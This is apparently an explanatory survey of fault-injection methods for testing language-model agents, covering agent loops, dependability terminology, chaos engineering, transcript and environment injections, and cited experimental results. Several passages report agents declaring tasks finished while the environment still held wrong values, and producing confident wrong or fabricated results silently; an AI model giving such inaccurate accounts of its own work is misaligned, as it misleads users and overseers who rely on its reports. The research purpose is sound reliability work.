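# Techniques for injecting faults into language-model agent runs

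## Agent runs, faults and recovery

Fault injection tests a system by deliberately causing faults and observing how the system responds. Engineers have long used it on hardware, operating systems and internet services. More recently, researchers have applied it to agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using files, databases, web pages or other software. An agent that books flights or repairs programs will eventually encounter a tool that times out, a file with a missing row, or a mistake it made ten steps earlier. Researchers can inject such faults, rather than wait for them to occur, to test whether the agent still finishes the job correctly.

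### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The harness, a program around the model, sends the model text, and the model answers with a message or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as read a file. The harness executes the request, appends the tool result to the text, and sends the whole text to the model again. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) describes the loop as ending when the agent decides that it has enough information and that no further tool call is worthwhile.

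The transcript is the growing text that holds the instructions, the model's earlier turns, its tool calls and their results. The environment state is everything outside the transcript that the agent's actions can read or change, such as files, databases and running programs. Authors define "agent" differently, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes the harness in the term. For fault injection, it helps to treat the harness separately, because an experimenter often changes what it delivers and leaves the model unchanged.

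In a very small example task, an agent has to add up the amounts in a sales file and write the total to a report. The file has four rows: 120, 80, 150 and 50 euros.

| Step | What happens | What the transcript gains | Environment state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user gives the task | The instruction | Four rows in the sales file, empty report |
| 2 | The model asks to read the sales file | A tool call | As before |
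| 3 | The harness reads the file | A tool result: 120, 80, 150, 50 | As before |
| 4 | The model adds the amounts and asks to write 400 to the report | A tool call | As before |
| 5 | The harness writes to the report | A tool result: confirmation | The report contains 400 |
| 6 | The model replies that it has finished, without a tool call, and the harness ends the run | A closing message | The report contains 400 |

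After step 3, the model's transcript contains four numbers but not the file itself. If somebody changed the file between steps 3 and 4, the transcript would stay the same and the model would still write 400. If the harness instead garbled the tool result, the model would add up the wrong numbers even though the file was intact.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) makes the same point formally, using a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which the agent cannot see. The agent draws its next action from a distribution that depends only on the history of its observations and actions, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, o_t)$, so $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state, $s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t,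 a_t)$, and emits a new observation, $o_{t+1} \sim \Omega(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})$. In the sales task it hardly matters that the state is hidden, since one reading brings the whole file into the transcript. In a company's workspace with millions of documents, the paper's own example, the agent sees only a small part of the state. An experimenter can therefore run three quite different kinds of experiment, by interfering with the state, with an observation on its way to the agent, or with the history itself.

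### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech mixes up. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

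Suppose the tool that reads the sales file has a bug that drops the last row. The bug is the fault. When the agent reads the file, the transcript receives three amounts instead of four, which is the error. If the agent adds them up and writes 350, the report is wrong, which is the failure. If the agent knows there should be four rows, opens the file another way and writes 400, the error never becomes a failure. If the last row is blank, the bug does no harm, and Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant.

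Whether an event is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. One component's failure is an external fault for any component that relies on it, so the missing row is a failure to whoever maintains the tool and a fault to the agent. The established term "fault injection" covers tests that introduce errors directly as well as tests that introduce faults. An experimenter who writes a false total into the transcript is therefore said to inject a fault, even though no fault caused the error. Whether an event is a failure also depends on the specification. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may repair a malformed tool call and lose nothing, whereas an unauthorized disclosure is a failure however good the final answer is.

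An injection, then, is a deliberate and recorded change to the transcript, a tool result, the environment state or the instructions during a run. A run without one is a clean run, and a run of the same task with one is a faulted run. Recovery means finishing the task correctly after the fault has taken effect. (Avižienis and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for handling the error and the fault behind it.)

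Both parts of this definition need checking, because an agent that never calls the broken tool has not recovered from anything, and a task can pass its test while the damage remains. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) let agents continue from a point just after an error in AppWorld, a set of simulated personal applications. The agent passed AppWorld's test of success in 84 of these continuations, but in 40 of those the original error remained at the end, and some still had a duplicate payment.

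Clean runs provide the baseline for measuring a fault's effect. If $p_c$ is the share of clean runs that end correctly and $p_f$ the share of faulted runs that do, $p_c - p_f$ estimates the effect of the injection, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the estimate applies only within the conditions tested. A single pair of runs is not enough, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and found that two clean runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Of the four kinds of fault in the study, only removing a tool lowered agreement with the clean run clearly below that level, to 39.9%. Every field of the final state had to match, so two different but equally good endings counted as a disagreement. Still, an experimenter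 who compared each faulted run with only one clean run would have attributed much ordinary variation to the faults.

### Why ordinary benchmarks say little about recovery

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic check of the outcome. Agent benchmarks mostly report the share of tasks solved in a single run under ideal conditions, a practice that Gupta (2025) criticizes in *ReliabilityBench*. Agents make mistakes during these runs, and the infrastructure occasionally breaks, but these problems occur by chance and the score does not show them.

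Two agents that each attempt the sales task a hundred times can both score 95 for different reasons. Suppose one misreads a row in twenty runs and catches the error in fifteen of them, while the other misreads a row in only five runs and never catches it. The first may be much better at recovering, or its errors may just have been easier to spot, and we can't tell which from the scores. Dokme and colleagues conclude that, in general, recoveries are comparable only if the agents face the same error from the same state. Agents that are better at avoiding mistakes also give a benchmark fewer chances to observe recovery.

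Naturally occurring faults also occur at different points in a run. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task, back to the first error. The median position of that error was 18% of the way into the run. It occurred while the system was carrying out an operation in 34 runs, while it was planning in 24, while it was setting up the task in 13, and at some later stage in the remaining 24. A language model annotated the runs, so the positions may be inexact. The sample includes only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents recover.

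A simple text search of the same data showed that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the lead agent, and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. These runs would appear in benchmark results as ordinary wrong answers.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many faults in the messages between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to reproduce by watching a live system. Injection lets the experimenter choose what goes wrong and when, and repeat the same fault for every agent.

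Injected faults can be unrealistic. Dokme and colleagues object that most recovery benchmarks use faults that are easy to notice, such as a failed call or a missing acknowledgment, while an agent's own mistakes usually produce no such signal. For example, an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a success message. They therefore collected 4,568 attempts by ten models, picked out 129 genuine errors, rebuilt the situation just after each one and had other agents continue from there. Every agent thus faces the same real errors. However, the method needs a large stock of recorded runs and covers only the mistakes that agents happened to make. The objection also applies more to the faults chosen so far than to injection itself, since experimenters can inject faults that produce no error signal.

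### From software fault injection to agents

Fault injection is much older than language models. According to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), classical fault injection introduced faults at the boundaries of hardware, operating systems and programming interfaces. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) surveys the branch that deals with faulty software, which aims to anticipate worst cases. Agent researchers could well copy the approach of two tools from 2011, FATE and DESTINI. FATE systematically injected many combinations of failures, and DESTINI compared the system's behavior with a written specification of how it should recover. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* observes that without the specification, fault injection shows only that the system survived something.

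Netflix took the idea into live services. Its program Chaos Monkey picked virtual machines at random from those that ran the company's production services and shut them down, during working hours so that engineers could respond. The aim was to push engineers into designing services that could stand the loss of a machine. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, turned the practice into a recipe for experiments:

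1. Choose a measurable sign that the system is behaving normally, its steady state.
2. Predict that this measure will hold up in a control group and in an experimental group alike.
3. Introduce a realistic event, such as a crashed server, in the experimental group.
4. Look for a difference between the groups that would refute the prediction.

Their worked example concerns the service that records where a viewer stopped watching. If the service is down, the film can start from the beginning, so viewers may complain but can still watch. The engineers make all requests to the service fail for a small percentage of users, leave a control group untouched, and compare how many video streams start per second in the two groups.

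In *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering*, Owotogbe (2025) proposed applying chaos engineering to groups of cooperating agents by subjecting them to agent failures and communication delays. The paper is a plan for a doctoral project due to finish in December 2028. Its first results come from a review of the chaos engineering literature, and it reports no experiments on agents.

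ChaosLLM, from the same year, does report small-scale experiments. Iannillo placed a thin layer of software between an agent and its tools without changing either. The layer can make a tool unreachable, slow it down, make it hang forever or falsify its answer. It falsifies an answer either by changing it subtly, so that it stays plausible, or by scrambling it, so that it is obviously garbled. Three OpenAI models each attempted five easy tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, three times under each fault, for a total of 225 runs. The combined outcomes for the three models were as follows:

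| Fault | Correct | Wrong without any warning | Timeout or error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| Tool slow | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool hangs | 15 | 2 | 28 |
| Answer garbled | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| Answer subtly wrong | 20 | 24 | 1 |

(Iannillo's text gives 26 subtly wrong answers, but the detailed results give 24.) The tasks are so simple that the models can often do without tools, which makes the results harder to interpret. In all 15 runs that ended correctly despite a hanging tool, the agent never called that tool, so the fault never took effect and the runs are not recoveries. It is harder to dismiss the last row, where a small, plausible change in a tool's answer produced a confident wrong result in about half the runs.

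Much of the Netflix method applies unchanged to agents, including the advance prediction, the control group, the realistic event, and the intervention at a boundary, which leaves the system under test as it is. But agents need a different measure of success. Basiri and colleagues cared most about availability, which streams per second measures well. An agent whose tool has dropped a row is still available. It reads the file, writes 350 and reports that it has finished, so measuring availability would not detect the fault.

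The older theory of Avižienis and colleagues already covers this case, because it separates wrong content from halts, and failures that come with a warning from those that do not. With agents, wrong content without a warning becomes a central concern. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) calls this "fail-plausible" and documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in one working agent system. They stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. People looking at the output as users discovered about 70% of them, and automated tests of the code found almost none. These figures come from a single system, and results may differ in others.

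Fault injection can test whether an agent notices a fault, as well as whether it recovers. Kraishan remarks that classical tests recorded only whether a system recovered, because conventional software has no awareness to measure. An agent's messages show how it interprets the situation, and an experimenter can check that interpretation. In Kraishan's trials, agents treated a tool result as a problem 91.3% of the time when it carried an explicit error and 58.8% of the time when it was plausible but wrong. They also did so in 26.8% of clean runs, with no injected fault, so some of their apparent vigilance towards wrong values may be just a general habit of reporting problems.

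## What each type of injection isolates

An experimenter designing an injection first has to decide what to alter. A wrong total in a sales report can come from a false sentence in the transcript, a faulty tool, a damaged file or a confusing page, and an agent needs a different ability to deal with each. If the experimenter alters two of these at once and the agent fails, it may be unclear which ability the agent lacks.

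### Environment, process and transcript

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) defines a process state $p_t$ alongside the environment state $s_t$ and the history $h_t$ (the transcript). The process state covers what the running programs hold in memory, such as open files and the current position of a random number generator. To continue a run from the middle, one has to restore both the environment state and the process state, which together form the executable state $x_t = (s_t, p_t)$.

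The process state is easy to forget. If the tool that reads the sales file fails at random one time in twenty, the position of the random number generator determines whether the next read fails. Two runs can therefore differ even though their files are identical, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found when they restored their own snapshots.

Their paper is about explaining failures. Researchers often read a finished transcript and name the cause of the failure, but from the transcript alone they cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want them to test the explanation by freezing a run partway, altering only what the explanation names, and letting the same agent continue. They distinguish four classes of alteration to the history:

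1. **Healed history:** the experimenter repairs the errors in place or substitutes a correct history. A turn that gave the total as 350 now gives 400.
2. **Provenance swap:** the text stays the same to the last byte but comes from somebody else. The sentence "The total is 350" moves from the model's own turn to a message from the user or a tool.
3. **Placebo or length-matched synthetic history:** harmless or idealized text takes the place of the real turns, with the same number of turns and of tokens, the word fragments that models process.
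4. **Counterfactual injection:** the experimenter inserts an error, an outdated value or a summary of earlier turns where the run had none.

A proposed experiment would combine several of these injections, but nobody has run it yet. Comparing a healed history with the original would show the effect of the errors. Comparing the same text attributed to two different authors would show the effect of authorship, and comparing a short history with a long, harmless one would show the effect of length. The three effects may not add up to the total decline in performance, because each comparison uses different text.

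### Changing the transcript, or the world as well

All four classes of injection leave the executable state unchanged. An experiment that uses one of them therefore estimates what Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a controlled direct effect, the effect of what the agent is shown while the state is held fixed. An error that has changed the state also does harm through that change. To estimate the error's total effect, the experimenter has to start a second run from before the error or alter the transcript and the state together.

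Let $Y(h, x)$ be the probability that a run ends correctly if the agent continues from transcript $h$ and executable state $x$. Let $(h_e, x_e)$ be the situation after an error and $(h_c, x_c)$ the situation if the error had not happened. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(h_c,x_c)-Y(h_e,x_e)}_{\text{total effect}}=\underbrace{\big[Y(h_c,x_c)-Y(h_c,x_e)\big]}_{\text{through the world}}+\underbrace{\big[Y(h_c,x_e)-Y(h_e,x_e)\big]}_{\text{through the transcript}}$$

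Suppose the agent makes an addition error and writes 350 to the report instead of 400. The experimenter heals the transcript to show 400 but leaves 350 in the report. Nothing in the healed transcript prompts the model to recheck the report, so it declares the task finished and the run fails. With the original transcript, the model might have noticed the error and corrected the report. The transcript term is therefore zero or negative, and one could wrongly conclude that the error was harmless. The error's total effect may still be large, because without it the report would have been correct.

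The problem comes from the pair $(h_c, x_e)$, which combines a repaired history with a damaged world. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this pair "off-support", meaning that the agent's own runs don't produce it. For example, in the repaired history, the agent writes 400, but the report still contains 350.

The pair can also arise without deliberate injection, because some harnesses shorten or repair long transcripts and can clean up the account of an error without undoing the error itself. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) also reports disagreements that nobody had planted. The agent declared the task done in 1,074 of 1,350 runs, and in 393 of those the environment held a wrong value that a tool result had confirmed as set. Those transcripts still contained the wrong value, so they were less misleading than healed transcripts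 would have been.

The same paper tests what healing does. The benchmark asks the agent to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up values with tools. At 319 points where an agent had stored a wrong value, the experimenters put the correct value into the transcript in one of two ways and had another model continue. When a note from the user identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% when the note was empty but the same length. When the transcript was rewritten so that the agent seemed to have stored the correct value already, accuracy was 44%, compared with 50% with the original transcript. The two edits also differ in who appears to have written them and in whether they imply that work remains, so the truthfulness of the edits may not be the only cause of the gap. But the fall from 50% to 44% would be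 expected if a clean transcript hides work that still needs doing.

A second experiment varied the transcript and the world independently. On AppWorld, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They kept the success message or replaced it with a failure message, and they kept the change or removed it. Two models then continued, for a total of 1,040 runs. The shares of tasks completed were:

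| Message in the transcript | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The success message lowered performance by 17 percentage points when it was false and raised it by 10 when it was true. The difference of 27 points has a 97.5% confidence interval from 14 to 42. Six of the eight models showed a clearly positive difference when tested separately. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed.

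This interaction matters for the equation above, which measures the effect of the world under the clean transcript. Measuring it under the faulty transcript would be equally valid, but the two ways of splitting the total agree only if transcript and world do not interact. Here they clearly do, so it makes little sense to attribute a fixed share of an error's harm to the transcript. For this reason, *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), which studies chat models with a long-term memory, splits an error's total effect into a route through the stored memory, a route through later questions, and the interaction of the two. Repairing the memory helped more than repairing the questions, and repairing both removed nearly all of the remaining error.

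*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows another way that unnatural combinations can arise. Mahale estimates the direct effect of a single step by changing it and keeping all later actions as recorded. In a small mathematical example, a later step copies an earlier value nine times out of ten. Changing the value but keeping the later step fixed gives a run that the agent would produce only one time in ten. Mahale therefore reports that probability next to the estimate.

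The same example gives another reason not to use a single run as the baseline. Resampling a step that has no influence, then running every later step afresh, moves the expected outcome away from the recorded one by exactly as much as resampling the decisive step does. It is safer to compare faulted continuations with unaltered continuations from the same point.

### Five injections with the same total

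Five injections can lead the agent in the sales task to write 350 instead of 400. In the table, the experimenter makes the change before the agent writes anything to the report.

| Injection | What the model sees | Rows in the file | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False turn | Four rows and a claim that they add up to 350 | Four | 400 |
| Altered read | Three rows | Four | 400 |
| Deleted row | Three rows | Three | 400, if the agent can recover the row |
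| Second page | Three rows and a link to the next page | Four | 400 |
| New request | Four rows and a request to leave out the last | Four | 350 |

In the false turn, only the arithmetic is wrong. After step 3, the experimenter inserts a turn in the model's name that gives the total as 350, just below the four correct amounts. The model can find the error without another tool call by adding the amounts again, and it should then write 400. This injection therefore tests whether the model checks its own earlier statements against evidence it already has. If the experimenter also inserts a call that writes 350, they must decide whether to put 350 into the real report. If the transcript contains a confirmation of the write but the report is empty, the agent faces a second fault, and either fault could cause a failure.

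In the altered read, the file is intact and the tool result is wrong. The agent should read the file in another way and write 400, which tests whether it verifies what its tools return. Whether we can fairly call 350 a failure depends on the available evidence. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, give five conditions for an observation to count as evidence against an injected falsehood:

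- It comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false observation.
- It concerns the same thing.
- It concerns the same state of that thing.
- The injection has not altered it to agree with the falsehood.
- Together with what the agent already knows, it is enough to contradict the falsehood.

A second read that uses the same broken tool fails the fourth condition, and last month's row count fails the third. A current count of four rows from a working tool meets all five conditions.

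A run supports the claim that an agent went ahead despite counterevidence only if that evidence appeared before the agent first used the false information. Among the runs in which an agent relied on the false information, He and colleagues found 44 with valid counterevidence, but it appeared before the first use in only 17. Researchers can also guarantee in advance that the agent has another way to reach the goal. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) does this for every task, using real files and databases and applying the faults in a layer between them and the agent.

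Deleting the fourth row from the file gives the model the same three amounts as altering the read. Since the model acts only on its transcript, it will respond the same way at first, apart from its usual randomness. The runs differ once the agent investigates. Reading the file another way recovers the missing row if the read was altered, but only confirms that there are three rows if the fourth was deleted. In that case the agent needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a backup, the original invoices or a row count in another document. It should restore the row and write 400, or tell the user that a row is missing if it can't restore it. If no trace of the row exists anywhere, 350 is a reasonable answer and the run tests nothing. Using both injections helps to separate the agent's ability to notice a problem from its ability to repair it.

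Repair should be tested separately, because agents that can do a task from scratch often leave existing damage unrepaired. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), coding agents took over projects that contained faulty earlier work. They passed 14.4% to 47.7% of the tests that failed at the handover, but 72.8% to 88.4% of the same tests when they started from a clean project. Every agent had inspected the earlier changes. *ChainSWE* (2026) gave agents several bugs to fix in a row and then retried the later bugs in a correctly repaired project. Of the 663 failures on later bugs, 318 disappeared. Giving the agents a fuller record of the earlier conversation rarely helped, presumably because the damage was in the code.

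If the row disappears after the agent has read the file, the agent's information is stale, and the right total depends on whether the deletion was an accident or a legitimate update. In an example of a legitimate update from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent read that a shop offered free shipping on orders of 100 or more, somebody then lowered the threshold to 50 in the file, and the agent still denied free shipping for an order of 60.

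In an experiment of this kind, the experimenter decides separately whether to change the world and whether to show the agent the change. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) moved a clinic appointment to another location after the agent had seen the old one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 bookings without further information, 2 of 16 with a reminder to check the source, and 15 of 16 with the new location on the screen. The underlying record changed in the same way in all three conditions, so the differences reflect what the agent was shown, not how hard the change itself was.

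For the second-page injection, suppose the agent reads the sales figures from a web table instead of a file. The first page correctly shows three of the four rows, and the fourth is on the second page. A link to the next page, or a label such as "1–3 of 4", reveals that a row is missing. The agent should open the second page and write 400. This tests whether the agent can find information after the layout has changed, but not if the experimenter also hides the link. *StressWeb* (2026) also changes how a page presents its content, in one version by resizing, rotating and shifting elements, and in another by adding redundant or obscure code. Unlike a second page, which requires the agent to look further, these changes make the right element harder to identify.

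The new request tests whether the agent can adapt to a changed goal. Nothing has gone wrong, so "recovery" isn't quite the right word for a success. The user's message is all the evidence the agent needs to write 350, and if the report already contains 400, the agent also has to replace it. Comparing this injection with the other four is still useful, because an agent that distrusts every surprise could do well on those and fail this one. The grader's expected answer has to change too, or the grader will mark 350 as wrong. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) adds to, revises or retracts parts of a request while the agent works. *DynaRev* (2026) changes the request once the agent reaches a stage that every successful run must pass through. For instance, the user asks for nonstop flights only after the agent has seen the search results.

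### Matching the injection to the question

Faults can also enter through the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one random weight per faulted run and left the tools and environment fault-free. Agents still finished the task correctly in 3.3% to 25.9% of runs with malformed tool calls, depending on the model. When several agents work together, faults can enter through their messages. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injects 15 types of fault by modifying prompts, rewriting agents' outputs and rerouting messages.

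For a single agent with an intact model, the choice looks like this:

| Research question | What to inject | What to leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent catch a mistake in its own reasoning? | A false turn in the model's name | Tool results and environment |
| Does it matter who seems to have made the mistake? | The same text under another author | Wording and environment |
| Do earlier errors do harm, or only the length of the transcript? | Harmless text of equal length, as a comparison | Environment |
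| Does the agent verify what its tools return? | An altered tool result | The underlying data |
| Can it repair real damage? | A change to files or records before it reads them | Tools and instructions |
| Does it notice that its information is out of date? | A change to files or records after it has read them | The existing transcript |
| Can it find information in a changed interface? | A new layout or an extra page | The underlying data |
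| Can it adapt to a changed goal? | A new message from the user | Data and tools |
| How much does an error cost in total? | The error together with its consequences in the environment | Everything before the error |

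## Writing wrong steps into the transcript

To test whether an agent can recover from its own mistake, an experimenter can write a mistake into the transcript as if the agent had made it. In the sales task, the mistake could be a sentence that gives the total as 350 instead of 400, or a tool call that writes 350 to the report. The experimenter can either execute the call or just make the transcript show that it ran.

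### From a clean run to a faulted one

The procedure starts from a recorded clean run:

1. Choose a clean run that ended correctly, and a step at which the mistake should appear.
2. Cut the transcript at that step. Correct later turns would give the answer away.
3. Restore the environment state at that step, either from a snapshot (a saved copy) or by prefix replay, which means executing the run's recorded actions again up to that step. Replay does not always reproduce the state exactly, so its accuracy needs a separate check.
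4. Write the wrong step in the format of the agent's other turns. If the agent normally explains each tool call in a sentence, the inserted call needs a sentence too.
5. Execute the step, invent a result for it, or leave the turn unfinished.
6. Let the agent continue without any hint that something has changed, and repeat the continuation several times.
7. Continue equally often from the same point without the wrong step, as a baseline.
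8. Save the inserted text, its position, its source and the result that the agent saw.

The choice in item 5 decides whether the transcript and the environment still match when the agent takes over.

### Three forms of the same mistake

The smallest intervention is to write the start of the model's current turn and let the model finish it. This is the simplest kind of prefilling, which means supplying text that the transcript presents as the model's own.

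| Message | Content | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | 120, 80, 150, 50 | Harness |
| Opening of the model's turn | "The four amounts add up to 350, so" | Experimenter |
| Rest of the same turn | Whatever comes next | Model |

The opening that the caller writes for the model's turn has to include the error. If it stopped after "add up to", the model could write the correct total, 400, and there would be no fault. The opening also shouldn't extend so far into a tool call that the model can only close the brackets. No action has taken place yet, so the report is still empty, and the transcript is consistent with that. This form needs an interface that lets the caller begin the model's turn, and it mainly tests whether the model corrects itself before acting.

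Alternatively, the experimenter can add a complete earlier turn and invent the tool result.

| Message | Content | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | 120, 80, 150, 50 | Harness |
| Tool call | Write 350 to the report | Experimenter |
| Tool result | "Report saved" | Experimenter |
| Next turn | Whatever comes next | Model |

The harness never executes this call, so the report stays empty and the false confirmation acts as a second fault, like the false success messages in the AppWorld experiment. An agent that then writes 400 may have found the arithmetic error, or it may only have noticed the empty report and started again. An invented turn causes less trouble if its call only reads data, because a real read wouldn't have changed the environment either, but a second read may still contradict the invented result.

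If the harness really executes the wrong call, the tool supplies the result and the report changes.

| Message | Content | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | 120, 80, 150, 50 | Harness |
| Tool call | Write 350 to the report | Experimenter |
| Tool result | The tool's real confirmation | Harness, after executing the call |
| Next turn | Whatever comes next | Model |

Executing the call shows the agent a completed mistake and keeps the transcript consistent with the environment. It also produces real side effects. For example, a mistaken order in a simulated shop may lower the stock and send a confirmation email. The agent then has to repair these effects as well as reconsider its mistake, so this is the right form for estimating the total effect of an error. The experimenter must be able to rebuild the environment for every repetition and must isolate it from the outside world, where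 effects such as a sent email can't be reversed. The call may also fail or do no damage, so the experimenter should inspect the state before the agent continues.

### Where the wrong step comes from

The simplest source of wrong steps is a template such as "The total is X", which the experimenter fills in with a wrong number. The experimenter knows the exact size of the error and can give every agent the same one. Templates suit tasks whose steps all look alike. In more varied tasks, they easily produce mistakes that no agent would make, such as a total of 9,000 for four small amounts.

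In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) use a legal but wrong tool call. They train small models on recorded expert runs and don't set out to test recovery, but an experimenter can adapt their method. What they call the recovery-context variant inserts a mistake and its correction before a randomly chosen step of the expert run. In their example, the agent has to find a customer's order:

| Message | Expert run | Recovery-context variant |
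|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Find the user Alice | Find the user Alice |
| Tool result | User ID 123 | User ID 123 |
| Inserted tool call | None | Get the product for user ID 123 |
| Inserted tool result | None | Error: no results |
| Next tool call | Get the order for user ID 123 | The same, after a remark that the previous call failed |

The wrong tool always comes from the run's own list of tools, because an invented name could break the exact-match scoring. Chen and Yuille make up the error message without executing anything. A failed lookup changes no data, so the transcript doesn't seriously conflict with the environment, although a live product tool might have returned a different error.

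One could turn this example into a test of recovery by cutting it after the error message, so that the model has to find the correction itself. The fault would still be loud, meaning that it produces an error, so the test would show only whether the agent chooses a better tool after being told of a failure. To test a silent fault, one could insert a call that succeeds but fetches the wrong Alice's order.

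The training results provide little evidence about recovery. When Chen and Yuille left out the recovery-context variant, a 2-billion-parameter model fell from 85.5% to 78.5% on altered tool-use tasks and from 90.9% to 89.2% on the original ones. The alterations include renaming tools, reordering arguments and adding irrelevant text, but none of them puts a mistake into the agent's history.

Another part of the same method could supply more lifelike mistakes. At each step of an expert run, Chen and Yuille sample four possible actions from the model in training. They drop invalid actions and those that match the expert's, then keep the remaining action that the model considers most probable. They use it only as a negative example in training, but an experimenter could insert or execute it as a mistake that this model is prone to make. One drawback is that a step yields no mistake when all four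 samples are correct, so the test would cover only steps where the model is already unreliable. Different models would also receive different mistakes.

Researchers can also prompt a language model to make a particular kind of mistake. In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) needed failed runs in which they knew the decisive error, the earliest one from which the system cannot recover. In each run, they picked a step uniformly at random and restarted the agent there with a prompt describing one kind of error from a published taxonomy. If the run then failed, they labelled that step as the decisive error. They produced 1,200 failed runs for each combination of two multi-agent systems and two sets of mathematics problems.

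A model instructed to make a mistake can fit it to the situation, and the experimenter can request the same kind of error across many tasks. But the model may make a different error or none at all, so somebody has to check the result. The experimenter should also remove the instruction before the agent continues. Otherwise, the agent may make a later mistake because it is still following the instruction, rather than because it failed to recover.

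Errors written on instruction may also have a recognizable style. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to find these errors. After training, it scored the altered step above an ordinary step about 76% of the time, up from roughly 50%, which is chance. The model may have learned to spot bad mathematics, but it could also have got this result by learning the style of the instructed errors.

*StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite entire failed runs with different reasoning and a different root error. This produced 4,168 runs for training a system that locates errors. Such runs are of little use for a recovery experiment because they have no executed prefix from which an agent could continue.

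The most realistic mistakes are those that agents have made in real runs. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and annotated which agent and step caused each failure. A step from such a log refers to the files, names and earlier results of its own run, so it rarely fits into another. It fits best into a successful run of the same task, at a point where the two runs still match. Dokme and colleagues avoided this mismatch in *SecondChance* by rebuilding the situation just after each real error.

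Before using a step from a failed run, one should also check that it caused the failure. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state the criterion formally. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Replace the action at step $t$ of a failed run with a feasible correct one, keep everything before it, run the rest again, and call the result $\tilde{\tau}_t$. The root cause is the earliest step whose correction rescues the run:

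$$t^*=\min\{t : Z(\tau)=0 \text{ and } Z(\tilde{\tau}_t)=1\}$$

### Filling the history with errors

A single inserted mistake may have little effect on a long run, but a history full of mistakes could change how the model behaves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In the version used for this test, each turn gives one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If $D(k_t)$ is the number for the word in turn $t$, the correct total is $S_t=S_{t-1}+D(k_t)$.

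Sinha and colleagues found that a model's accuracy declined as the number of turns grew. Long transcripts may be harder to process whatever they contain, or the errors in them may lead to further errors. To separate these explanations, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of those was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Longer runs are more likely to contain an error even when a model's accuracy per turn stays constant. If a model gets every turn right with the same probability $p$, the probability that it completes $t$ turns without an error is $p^t$. For $p=0.99$ and $t=100$ that is about 37%, even though the model is still 99% accurate at turn 100. Measuring accuracy at a single late turn removes this effect, so lower accuracy at turn 100 means that the model has become less reliable.

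Let $A_1$ be the accuracy at the first turn and $A_{100}(e)$ the accuracy at turn 100 when a share $e$ of the earlier answers is wrong. The decline then has two parts:

$$A_1-A_{100}(e)=\underbrace{\big[A_1-A_{100}(0)\big]}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{\big[A_{100}(0)-A_{100}(e)\big]}_{\text{errors in the history}}$$

Sinha and colleagues found both parts in models that answered without reasoning first. Length affected larger models less. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Asking models to check their answers did not fully remove this effect. Deleting earlier turns reduced it.

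By contrast, Qwen3 models with "thinking" enabled, which have learned to reason before each answer, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, so they may have avoided the errors without detecting them.

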